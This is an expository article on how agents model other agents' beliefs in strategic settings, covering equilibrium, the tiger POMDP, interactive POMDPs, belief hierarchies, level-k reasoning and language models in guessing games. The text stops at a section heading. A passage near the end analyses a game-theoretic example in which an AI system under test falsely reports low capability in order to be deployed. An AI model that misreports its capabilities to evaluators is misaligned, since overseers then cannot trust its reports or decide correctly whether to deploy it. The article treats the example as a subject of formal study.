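# Modelling other agents' beliefs in strategic decisions, and whether those models can be observed or manipulated

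## Deciding when the outcome depends on someone else's decision

The outcome of many decisions depends on what someone else decides. A driver at a junction, a firm setting a price and a poker player facing a bet all need some idea of what another party will do, and that party is usually trying to predict them too. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists call such decisions strategic, and they call whatever makes the decision an "agent", whether it is a person, an organisation or a program. An agent making a strategic decision has to represent what the others believe and want, and so what they will probably do. Formal theories differ over what this representation should contain and whether one agent can inspect or alter what goes on inside another.

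The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difference with a river crossing. A traveller can choose between a safe bridge, a bridge under falling rocks and a bridge full of cobras. If rocks and snakes are the only dangers, he can watch for a while, put the risks at 10% and 20%, and take the safe bridge. Those risks do not depend on what he plans to do. Now suppose he is a fugitive and an armed pursuer is waiting at one of the bridges. The safe bridge is the obvious choice, so she will expect him there. That gives him a reason to choose another bridge, but she can work that out too, along with any other good reason he finds for picking a bridge.

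### Games, best responses and equilibrium

Game theorists describe such a situation as a game. A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the outcome. A strategy is a complete plan for what the player will do at every point where a choice might come up. A strategy that includes deliberate randomising is called a mixed strategy.

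The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prison sentences. Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other has chosen. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* gives a common set of payoffs, with the row player's number first:

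| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the row player thinks the other player will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating then brings 3*p* on average, and defecting brings 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), which is 1 + 4*p*. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + *p*, whatever *p* is, provided *p* stays the same whichever action the row player takes.

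A best response is an action or strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff, given what the player expects the others to do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, and they get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, but van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, points out that some games have equilibria only in mixed strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time.

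In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player doesn't need to predict what the other will do, because defection is the best response to any belief about the other's choice. In most games the best response depends on that belief, so the player needs a way to form and revise it.

### Belief and planning for a single agent

In most formal work on the subject, a belief is a probability distribution: the agent gives each possibility a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. When new evidence arrives, the agent revises the numbers by Bayes' rule:

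$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis and *e* is the evidence. The more strongly a hypothesis predicted the evidence, compared with its rivals, the more its probability rises.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, show how an agent can plan with such beliefs, using a small example called the tiger problem. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. It receives a reward of 10 for opening the prize door and a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and it hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again.

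Consider an agent with one step left, and let *b* be its probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door is worth

$$10b - 100(1-b) = 110b - 100.$$

Listening is worth −1, so opening the right-hand door is at least as good only when 110*b* − 100 ≥ −1, which means *b* ≥ 0.9. By symmetry, the agent should open the left-hand door only when it is at least 90% sure that the tiger is on the right. An agent with no idea where the tiger is would lose 45 on average by opening a door. On the last step, the agent listens only to avoid the risk of opening the wrong door, since it has no later step on which to use what it hears.

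With more steps left, listening starts to pay for itself. One growl from the left takes the agent from 50% to 85%, which is still short of the threshold: opening the right-hand door would be worth −6.5. A second growl from the left takes it to

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.97,$$

and opening the right-hand door is now worth about 6.7. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the two cancel and the agent is back at 50%. For an agent that expects to play on indefinitely, Kaelbling and colleagues found a very simple optimal rule: keep listening until one side is two growls ahead.

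Reducing the accuracy of listening to 65% raised the required lead to five growls. A lead of four would make the agent about 92% sure, which is enough to act on at the last step. An agent with more steps left does better to wait, because it can still gather more information for a small penalty.

The tiger problem is an example of a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP has six parts:

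- a set of states *S* (tiger left, tiger right);
- a set of actions *A* (open left, open right, listen);
- a transition function *T*, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- a set of observations Ω (growl left, growl right);
- an observation function *O*, which gives the probability of each observation;
- a reward function *R*.

After taking action *a* and observing *o*, the agent updates its belief *b* by Bayes' rule:

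$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum moves the old belief forward through the effects of the action, and the factor *O* weights the result by how well each state predicted the observation. The new belief contains everything in the agent's past that bears on the current state, so the agent can forget the history and plan from the belief alone. The value of a belief is then

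$$U(b) = \max_{a}\Big[\sum_{s} b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid a,b)\,U(b')\Big],$$

that is, the expected reward now plus the expected value of the beliefs that may follow, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. This is why an agent will sometimes pay for information. Listening earns nothing in itself, but it leads to beliefs from which the agent can act well.

### Three ways to treat another agent

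A second person can also stand in front of the doors. She hears growls separately from the first agent, and the tiger moves when she opens a door. The first agent can treat her as noise in the environment, as a player who follows an equilibrium strategy, or as someone with a model of her own.

A POMDP doesn't represent other agents separately, so the simplest way to include one is through the transition function. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, tried this on the tiger problem by letting each door open with probability 0.1 on every turn. Growls then become weaker evidence of where the tiger is, because it may have moved between one growl and the next. Two growls from the left now make the agent about 95% sure instead of 97%. A larger problem than this small loss of confidence is that the 0.1 never changes. Even if the agent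 watched the other agent for a thousand turns and saw that she never opened a door without first hearing two growls, it would still treat her actions as random.

The traditional approach in game theory is to work out an equilibrium of the whole game and assume that the other player will play her part in it. This does treat her as someone with reasons. It also ends the circular reasoning between the fugitive and his pursuer, because each can choose a bridge at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by guessing.

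The remaining option is to model her, meaning to describe her in a way that lets the first agent predict her behaviour. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model as a function that takes in some of the history of the interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent. It can be as simple as a count of her past moves, or it can include her hearing, her payoffs and her current belief about the tiger, from which the first agent works out what she will do next. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework, the interactive POMDP, adds such models to the set of states, so that the agent is uncertain about her in the same way as it is uncertain about the tiger. They argue that the resulting plans are never worse than those that treat her as noise, and usually better. However, her beliefs may include beliefs about the first agent's beliefs, and so on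 without end, so in general one can compute only approximate solutions.

### Why equilibrium is not enough as a guide to action

Few people would do the extra work of modelling other players if equilibrium determined what each player should do. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give two reasons why it does not, which they call non-uniqueness and incompleteness.

A game may have several equilibria. In the game Hi-lo, two players each choose "high" or "low". If both choose high they get 10 each, if both choose low they get 1 each, and if they differ they get nothing. Both choosing high and both choosing low are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses high with probability 1/11 and has an expected payoff of less than 1. Most people would expect sensible players to choose high, and they are probably right, but this does not follow from the definition of equilibrium. A player who is more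 than 10/11 sure that the other will choose low should also choose low.

Games with several equilibria pose a problem for one of the main arguments for equilibrium. Nash reasoned that a rational prediction should be unique, and that players who know it should have no reason to depart from it. As van Damme observes, it is hard to see how the prediction can be unique in such games. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general theory for selecting one equilibrium. Van Damme surveyed this and related theories and found that the requirements one might place on a solution easily conflict.

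Incompleteness means that an equilibrium strategy is a best response only if the other players also play their equilibrium strategies. If a player expects them to do something else, the definition doesn't imply that its own equilibrium strategy is a good choice. In Hi-lo, for example, a player who chooses high earns nothing if the other chooses low.

Even where equilibrium play is safe, it can fail to exploit weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random guarantees an average of zero against any opponent, even one that always plays rock. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) had 43 programs from competitions held in the early 2000s play matches of 1,000 rounds, with a point for each win and a point off for each loss. Uniform random play averaged 0.00 per match.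 A program called Greenberg, which keeps many predictors of its opponent and follows whichever line of play has been doing best, averaged 288.15. Some of the 43 programs were deliberately weak, including one that always plays rock, so the gap reflects the quality of the opposition as much as Greenberg's skill.

Prediction is also risky, because a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone can be exploited in turn. Another program, Phasenbott, averaged 232.25 per match but lost by about 112 to the opponent it did worst against. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a study in which language models write game-playing programs, uses the same 43 opponents. Because of this risk, it scores each agent on both its average return and its worst loss.

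Some theorists would drop equilibrium as the standard of rational play. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, start from each player's own probabilities and argue that the search for "solution concepts" has blurred the difference between how people should play and how they do play. John Harsanyi objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this ignores important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be.

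Knowing that the other player is rational is more useful in some games than in others. A player can use this information by eliminating every strategy, for either player, that is not a best response to any belief about the other, then repeating the process with the strategies that remain. This leaves only defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it leaves both choices in Hi-lo, where a player who is certain that the other is rational still does not know what the other will do. Harsanyi's point is a good reason to include rationality in a model of another agent, but the model is still needed.

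### Two questions about another agent's model

An agent that models the woman at the doors wants above all to know what she currently believes. If it could see that she is 97% sure the tiger is on the left, it could predict that she is about to open the right-hand door. If it could also change that belief, it could choose which door she opens. Any theory of agents who model each other therefore has to settle whether one agent can see another's model and whether its actions can change that model. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi say that an agent can do neither directly, and this is what they mean by calling the agents autonomous.

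## What a model of another agent contains

A model of another agent has to predict the agent's actions from what it has observed. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore give a model three parts: the history of the agent's observations, a description of how the environment produces them, and a function that assigns a probability to each of the agent's actions given any such history. The definition doesn't specify how this function works. It can predict actions without representing the agent's reasons at all, or it can calculate what would be best for the agent given its beliefs.

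### Models with and without beliefs

A subintentional model predicts an agent's behaviour without ascribing beliefs or preferences to the agent. The simplest is the no-information model, which gives every action the same probability. Fictitious play, which Albrecht and Stone trace to work by Brown in 1951, treats the other agent as choosing at random with fixed but unknown probabilities, and estimates them from how often that agent has taken each action. A finite-state controller, also a subintentional model, has a limited number of internal states. Each state prescribes an action, and each observation moves the controller to its next state.

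An intentional model represents the other agent as having beliefs and preferences and choosing rationally. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the "intentional stance".

Suppose she and the first agent both start with no idea where the tiger is, and both listen twice. The first agent hears two growls from the left. It can see that she listened, but it doesn't know what she heard. It also knows that her hearing and payoffs match its own, that she thinks she is alone, and that she expects to keep playing indefinitely. She will therefore open a door as soon as she has heard two more growls from one side than from the other.

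If the tiger is on the left, the chance that she heard two growls from the left is 0.85², or about 72%. The chance that she heard two from the right is about 2%, and otherwise she heard one from each side. The first agent is 97% sure that the tiger is on the left, so it can average over the two possible positions. Here is what three of the models predict for her next action:

| Model | Opens left | Listens | Opens right |
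|---|---|---|---|
| No-information | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Fictitious play | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Intentional | 4% | 26% | 70% |

In the figures for fictitious play, the first agent starts by treating every set of action frequencies as equally likely, which is equivalent to counting each action once before play begins. Each time she listens, fictitious play raises the predicted probability that she will listen again, even though listening brings her closer to opening a door.

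A finite-state controller can predict her actions here as well as the intentional model does. It needs only five states, one for each lead from two growls left to two growls right, and it opens a door in the two outermost states. The two models can make different predictions when something changes. Suppose her hearing gets worse, so that she hears the growl from the correct side only 65% of the time, and she knows this. Her best rule is now to wait for a lead of five growls. The intentional model predicts this once the first agent enters the new accuracy, while a controller copied from her past behaviour still predicts that she will act on a lead of two. If she keeps her old rule out of habit, the controller's prediction will be the correct one.

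### Types and frames

An intentional model specifies everything that bears on the other agent's choice, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call her type. Her type consists of her current belief, her possible actions and observations, her transition and observation functions, her rewards, and her optimality criterion, which determines how she weighs rewards over time. For example, she may want the highest total over the next three turns or discount later rewards. Her frame is her type without the belief. In the tiger problem, the frame includes how well she hears and how much she dislikes meeting the tiger. Her belief is a single number, the probability she assigns to the tiger being on the left.

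The frame alone is enough to make a prediction. Suppose it is her last turn, and the first agent has no idea what she believes, so it treats every number between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She opens the left door if her number is at most 0.1, opens the right door if it is at least 0.9, and otherwise listens. The first agent therefore expects her to open each door with probability 0.1. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi derived this figure the same way and used it when they treated her as noise.

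The first agent's prediction improves as it gathers evidence. In a three-turn example, it listens once, hears a growl from the left and hears no door creak, which suggests that the other agent listened too. With two turns to go, it predicts a 96.6% chance that the other agent listens, a 2.5% chance that she opens the right door, and a 0.9% chance that she opens the left. The right door is more likely than the left because she probably heard a growl from the left as well.

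Agents of different types can behave alike, which is a difficulty for intentional models. Someone who opens the right-hand door may be almost certain that the tiger is on the left, or she may be less certain but not much mind meeting it. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences*, tried to separate people's beliefs from their preferences in a negotiation game. Each player moved a piece towards a goal square on a four-by-four board of coloured squares, and needed a chip of the right colour for each move. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, each unused chip earned 10, and a player who fell short lost 25 points for each remaining square. One player, the proposer, offered to exchange chips with another, who could accept, take a rival offer that the proposer did not see, or refuse both.

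Earlier experiments with such games had found that people often offer more than they need to, which could reflect generosity or a mistaken belief that the other player would refuse anything less. Ficici and Pfeffer gave their model of the proposer one set of weights for the proposer's own preferences and another for those it attributes to the responder. They proved that the two sets can be distinguished in principle, because when an offer is so good that the responder is bound to accept, the proposer's attitude to it depends only on the proposer's own preferences. They then compared a version of the model in which proposers had correct beliefs about responders with one in which those beliefs could be wrong, and concluded that their subjects' beliefs were slightly wrong.

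### From an unknown game to unknown types

Unlike in the games described so far, players often don't know the payoffs. Suppose a shopkeeper is deciding whether to open in a town that already has one shop. If the rival has high costs, it will tolerate competition and the shopkeeper will earn 4. If it has low costs, it will start a price war and the shopkeeper will lose 6. The shopkeeper doesn't know the rival's costs, and so doesn't know which of these two games they are playing. Game theorists call this incomplete information.

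In 1967 and 1968 John Harsanyi proposed a way to turn such a situation into an ordinary game. In this larger game, chance first picks the rival's type, high-cost or low-cost, and reveals it only to the rival. Both players know the rules, but the newcomer can't see chance's move, just as a poker player can't see the other player's cards. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) describes this step as replacing incomplete information with imperfect information. ("MAIDs" are multi-agent influence diagrams, a way of drawing games.) If the newcomer thinks the rival has high costs with probability *q*, opening the shop is worth 4*q* − 6(1 − *q*), so it should open if *q* is above 0.6.

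The rival's beliefs matter as well as its costs. A high-cost rival might cut its prices early to look like a low-cost one, but this makes sense only if it thinks the newcomer is unsure which kind it faces. A newcomer that sees low prices has to consider whether the rival thinks that. A type therefore has to include beliefs about the other player's beliefs, and it is not obvious that a list of such beliefs can ever be complete.

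### Beliefs about beliefs

Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir in 1985, and Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel in 1993, showed how to build the complete list one layer at a time. To see the construction in the tiger problem, suppose that both agents start at 50%, both listen once, both know all this, and the first agent hears a growl from the left.

Its first layer is its belief about the tiger: 85% for the left. Its second layer is a belief about the tiger and her first layer together. She is now either 85% or 15% sure that the tiger is on the left, depending on what she heard:

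| | She is 85% sure of left | She is 15% sure of left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiger left** | 72.25% | 12.75% | 85% |
| **Tiger right** | 2.25% | 12.75% | 15% |
| **Total** | 74.5% | 25.5% | 100% |

The third layer adds her second layer, her own table of probabilities about the tiger and the first agent's belief. If she heard a growl from the left, her table is the same as the first agent's with the roles exchanged. If she heard one from the right, it is the mirror image of that table. The first agent therefore gives these two tables probabilities of 74.5% and 25.5%, respectively. It can add any number of further layers in the same way.

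In general, let *S* be the set of physical states and let Δ(*X*) stand for the set of all probability distributions over a set *X*. For two agents, the construction is

$$X_0 = S, \qquad X_n = X_{n-1} \times \Delta(X_{n-1}),$$

and the agent's belief at layer *n*, written *bₙ*, is a member of Δ(*Xₙ₋₁*). Each layer covers everything that the previous layer covered, and the other agent's belief about it as well.

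The layers must agree where they overlap. Under this coherence condition, removing the new part of the belief at layer *n* + 1 must leave the belief at layer *n*. In the table, the top row adds up to 85%, which matches the first layer. If it added up to 60%, the agent would have two different probabilities for the same event, and its beliefs would not determine which door it should open.

Brandenburger and Dekel showed that a coherent hierarchy, although it has infinitely many layers, is equivalent to a single probability distribution over the physical state and the other agent's whole hierarchy. If both agents are also certain that both are coherent, certain that both are certain of this, and so on, then each type is a belief about the state and the other agent's type, and further layers add nothing. Harsanyi's types are therefore a shorthand for the hierarchy that loses no information.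 In the tiger example, each agent needs only two types, "heard left" and "heard right", and the whole hierarchy follows from what each type believes about the tiger and the other agent's type. Foxabbott and colleagues use "coherence" for a related condition in models of this kind, that each agent is certain of its own beliefs.

### The common prior

The construction doesn't require different agents' beliefs to be related. In the tiger example they are related, because both agents started from the same probabilities and then updated on what they heard. If one is 85% sure the tiger is on the left and the other is 15% sure, they differ only because they heard different growls. A common prior is a single probability distribution from which all the agents' beliefs follow by updating on what each agent has observed.

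One can test for a common prior by checking that each agent's possible beliefs, weighted by their probability under the prior, average to the prior. Here each agent ends up at 85% half the time and at 15% the other half, which averages to the original 50%. A common prior gives Harsanyi's imaginary first move probabilities that everyone accepts, so theorists can treat the result as an ordinary game with a known chance move. Foxabbott and colleagues point out that without a common prior, there is no distribution from which the types could come.

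The usual argument for assuming a common prior is that rational people with the same information should reach the same conclusions, so any disagreement must come from a difference in information. Critics reply that Bayes' rule specifies how to update beliefs but not which beliefs to start with. In Kadane and Larkey's approach, each player starts with its own probabilities. Foxabbott and colleagues quote a textbook by Maschler, Solan and Zamir, which states that the situations that fit a common prior form "a set of measure zero" among all possible systems of beliefs. Loosely speaking, if the agents' beliefs were picked at random, they would almost never fit a common prior.

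This last argument is weaker than it looks, because people don't form their beliefs at random, and years of shared experience could well bring their priors together. A more serious problem with assuming a common prior is that it rules out an agent that is simply wrong about what is going on. If one agent is certain of something that another gives zero probability, they can't both have started from the same prior.

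### Cutting the hierarchy short

An infinite hierarchy of beliefs can be defined mathematically, but a program that has to act cannot use one. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that there are uncountably many types and only countably many computable models, so no program can represent most types. They therefore build a finite hierarchy from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats other agents as noise, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the state and about level-0 models of the other agent, which may be intentional or subintentional. A level-2 agent also considers level-1 models, and so on.

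The agent also solves its problem from the bottom level up. It solves each level-0 model to find out what the other agent would do, then uses the answers to convert each level-1 problem into a POMDP that it can solve. If the agent considers up to *M* models at each level, a problem with *l* levels requires it to solve on the order of *M^l* POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models per level and three levels.

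*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) reduces the computation by using a random sample of models. However, for each sampled model, the method draws the same number of models at the next level down, so the total still grows exponentially with depth. An agent with finitely nested beliefs also can't represent an opponent that reasons at its own level or higher.

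### Guessing two-thirds of the average

To study how many levels people use, economists have mostly relied on a guessing game that goes back to a remark by John Maynard Keynes. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) quotes the passage, in which Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers had to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to whoever came closest to the average choice. A sensible competitor would pick the faces she thought other competitors would expect each other to pick, rather than those she liked best or even those she thought others liked best.

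In the laboratory version, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so a guess above 66.7 makes no sense. If nobody guesses above 66.7, a guess above 44.4 makes no sense either. Repeating the argument leaves only 0, which is the Nash equilibrium.

Level-k models assume that people stop after a few steps of reasoning. A level-0 player picks at random, with an average of 50. A level-1 player thinks that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50. A level-2 player thinks that everyone else is at level 1, and a level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)*ᵏ*. The numbering differs from that of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, whose level-0 agent plans rationally against noise and so corresponds to level 1 here.

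It is a little odd for a level-3 player to think that everyone else is at exactly level 2. In a cognitive hierarchy model, a level-*k* player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. If *f*(*h*) is the share of players at level *h* and *s_h* is their guess, then

$$s_k = \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{\sum_{h=0}^{k-1} f(h)\,s_h}{\sum_{h=0}^{k-1} f(h)}.$$

The shares usually follow a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter τ, the average level in the population. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, who put forward the model in 2004, found that an average of about 1.5 steps fits data from many games. This makes 22% of players level 0, 33% level 1, 25% level 2 and 13% level 3. A level-2 player then expects levels 0 and 1 in the ratio two to three, and so an average guess of 40. Two-thirds of that is 26.7. The two models give these guesses:

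| Level | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) shows that the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models are ends of a single scale. Its formula multiplies the weight of each lower level by a factor that can shrink with that level's distance from the player's own. If the factor is close to zero, only the level immediately below counts, as in the level-k model. If it is 1, each lower level counts according to its true share, as in the cognitive hierarchy model.

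Most later work starts from the experiment in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995). According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), first-round guesses in Nagel's two-thirds game clustered near 37, far from the equilibrium of 0. No single level of reasoning produces that guess, so it is better understood as the result of a mixture of levels. A cognitive hierarchy with an average of 1.5 steps predicts a mean guess of about 33.5, and one with an average of one step predicts about 37.8, so Nagel's players seem to have averaged closer to one step.

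*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) obtained almost the same result thirty years later. In this method, team members suggest a choice to each other before they decide, which gives researchers a look at their reasoning. The mean suggestion was 36.56, and the choices were statistically indistinguishable from those in Nagel's first round. An earlier study with the same method found a mean of 43.93, a gap the new study attributes to differences between the two groups of participants. Players' estimates of what a level-0 player would choose also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 21, compared with 12 in the earlier study. Level-k models usually assume that everyone starts from 50, but someone who guesses 27 may have taken one step from 40 or a step and a half from 50, and researchers can't tell which from the guess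 alone.

Another reason not to treat a guess as a measure of how far someone can reason is that the best guess depends on what the player expects others to guess. A player who understands that the equilibrium is 0 should still guess about 25 if she expects the others to average 37. Agranov and colleagues found earlier that people guess lower against graduate students than against undergraduates, so their level depends at least partly on their model of the other players.

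### Language models and the people who play against them

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 large language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same game. Each model played 50 times under each of three descriptions of its opponents: humans, other AI models, and "AI models like you". Twenty-one models guessed clearly lower against AI models than against humans, with a median guess of 20 against humans and 0 against AI models of either kind. The other seven, mostly older or smaller, made no clear distinction or showed irregular patterns.

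The guess of 20 is a reasonable reply to people who average 30, so these models' guesses imply slightly more reasoning by people than Nagel's players showed. Kim calls the ability to distinguish between opponents "self-awareness", but a model that had only learned that computers are good at logic puzzles would also guess lower against computers. Telling a model that its opponents were "like you" lowered the mean guess only slightly further, from 5.4 to 3.7.

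The models may also recognise a famous game and recall the standard answers. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) disguised the description of the game for this reason. Teo looked for signs of recall in a different way, using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Besides the guessing game, the models played ten rounds of a public goods game, in which each of four players decides how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each player, so contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor worse off. People typically give about half at first and less in later rounds. The language models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and the models did not give less even when told that it was the last round.

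Teo concludes that a language model retrieves a level that suits the kind of game and doesn't revise its beliefs about the other players during play. That may be true of the models Teo tested, which were small and no longer new at the time, but it is doubtful as a general claim. Teo also describes a larger comparison by Affonso in 2026, which covered 25 models and 38 games, and in which the models did switch to defecting in the last round.

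People also change their play when they face language models. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which collects comparisons of this kind, cites a laboratory experiment in which people chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) used the two-player version of the game to identify strong reasoners. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is a safe choice whatever a player expects the other to do. The people who worked this out made up a disproportionate share of those who changed their guesses against language models.

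### Agents that are wrong about the game

Foxabbott and colleagues describe agents that may not know the rules of the game, unlike players in the guessing game, who may misjudge each other but all know the rules. They use influence diagrams, which represent a game as a network. Some nodes stand for chance events, some for decisions and some for payoffs, and the links show what affects what and what each agent sees before deciding. In an ordinary influence diagram, all agents know that the diagram is correct. Foxabbott and colleagues instead give each agent a probability distribution over possible diagrams, each with its own description of what the agents believe. A frame in an interactive POMDP already allows another agent to be mistaken about how its actions and sensors work. Here the agents can disagree about the structure of the game itself, including who sees what.

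Their example is a test of an AI system whose capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The system knows its capability and reports either "high" or "low". A human then decides whether to deploy it. The human is testing for honesty and can see the true capability, but the system believes the test is for dangerous capabilities and that the human sees only the report.

| | The true game | The game the system believes in |
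|---|---|---|
| **What the human sees** | The capability and the report | The report only |
| **Human's payoff for deploying** | 1 if the report is true, −5 if it is false | 1 if capability is low, −5 if it is high |
| **Human's payoff for not deploying** | 0 | 0 |
| **System's payoff** | 1 if deployed, −1 if not | 1 if deployed, −1 if not |

The system also believes that the human shares its view of the game, but the human knows the true game and knows about the system's mistake. No common prior fits this situation, because the system is certain that the true game is not being played. A shared prior would have to give the true game zero probability, and the human could then never have become certain of it by Bayes' rule.

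The system will presumably report "low" every time in order to be deployed. Nine times out of ten the report is true and the human deploys the system. Otherwise the human sees that the report is false and doesn't deploy it. The system's average payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although it would have got 1 by reporting truthfully. These strategies are therefore not an equilibrium of the true game. They are not an equilibrium of the game the system assumes it is playing either, because in that game the human can't tell true reports from false ones.

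Foxabbott and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium still exists in such settings, provided that everything is finite and the agents remember what they have seen and done. But Nash equilibrium doesn't constrain what the human does in the imagined game. A strategy has to specify the human's behaviour there as well as in the true game, but the human is certain that the imagined game is not real. Nothing they do in it affects their expected payoff, so any behaviour there counts as a best response. For example, the human could deploy at random in the imagined game, and the strategies would still form an equilibrium.

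This makes no sense from the system's point of view, because it believes that the human takes the imagined game seriously. If the system always reports "low", the report carries no information, and deploying is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to the human, which is better than nothing. The system should therefore expect the human to deploy it every time, and the equilibrium gives it no reason to expect random behaviour instead. The equilibrium also barely constrains what the system will do, because all reports are equally good against a human who decides at random. Foxabbott and colleagues object that Nash equilibrium fails to respect common knowledge of rationality here, because each agent responds well to the other's strategy but need not regard that strategy as sensible given what it thinks the other believes.

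They propose to cut the hierarchy of beliefs at a finite depth and to solve it from the bottom, which they call recursive best response. In the example they use three steps:

1. At the bottom, the system thinks that the human expects honest reports. A human with that expectation, who wanted to avoid dangerous capabilities, would deploy the system if and only if it reported "low".
2. The system's best response to such a human is to report "low" every time.
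3. The real human anticipates this, sees the true capability, and deploys the system only when the report is true.

This gives the behaviour one would expect, and at every step an agent does what is best given its beliefs. But the result depends on the starting assumption, just as level-k models depend on what level-0 players do. Suppose the system thought the human expected random reports instead of honest ones. The human would then learn nothing from a report, deploying would be worth 0.4 whatever the system reported, and the system would have no reason to prefer "low" to the truth.

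## The assumptions that other agents' models cannot be directly changed or seen

An interactive POMDP describes a situation from the point of view of one agent, *i*, who faces another agent, *j*. In the tiger problem, *i* is the first agent and *j* is the woman standing in front of the same doors. She may understand the situation differently, and *i* can only estimate how.

### The parts of an interactive POMDP

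Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi keep the six parts of a POMDP but change what goes into them:

- a set of interactive states, *ISᵢ* = *S* × *Mⱼ*, each of which combines a physical state (tiger left or tiger right) with a possible model of *j*;
- a set of joint actions, *A* = *Aᵢ* × *Aⱼ*, each of which combines an action by *i* with an action by *j*;
- a transition function, *Tᵢ* : *S* × *A* × *S* → [0, 1], which gives the probability of each next physical state after a joint action;
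- a set of observations, Ωᵢ, that *i* can make;
- an observation function, *Oᵢ* : *S* × *A* × Ωᵢ → [0, 1], which gives the probability of each observation after a joint action and the physical state it leads to;
- a reward function, *Rᵢ* : *ISᵢ* × *A* → ℝ.

In the two-agent tiger problem, each agent has three actions, so there are nine joint actions. Besides the growl, an agent that listens now hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right or silence. The creaks indicate what the other agent did with 90% accuracy. If *j* opens the left door, for example, *i* hears a creak from the left with probability 0.9, and a creak from the right or silence with probability 0.05 each. The payoffs are the same as in the one-agent problem and depend only on the agent's own action and the tiger's position, so *j* can affect *i*'s payoffs only by moving the tiger.

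Since *i* doesn't see what *j* does, it has to infer it from the creaks and its model of her. Suppose *i* has no idea where the tiger is and thinks that *j* will open each door with probability 0.1. If it then hears a creak from the left, it should conclude that there is a 67% chance she opened the left door, a 4% chance she opened the right one and a 30% chance she only listened. If *i* knows instead that *j* thinks the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, it is certain that she will listen, because opening a door would be a bad choice for her, and it should dismiss the same creak as a false alarm.

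The reward function takes in the whole interactive state, including the model of *j*. An agent may therefore care what another agent believes, for instance by wanting to be trusted, although Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi expect that usually only the physical state will matter. The transition and observation functions take in only the physical part of the interactive state, because the framework assumes that agents cannot directly change or observe each other's models.

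### What the two assumptions remove

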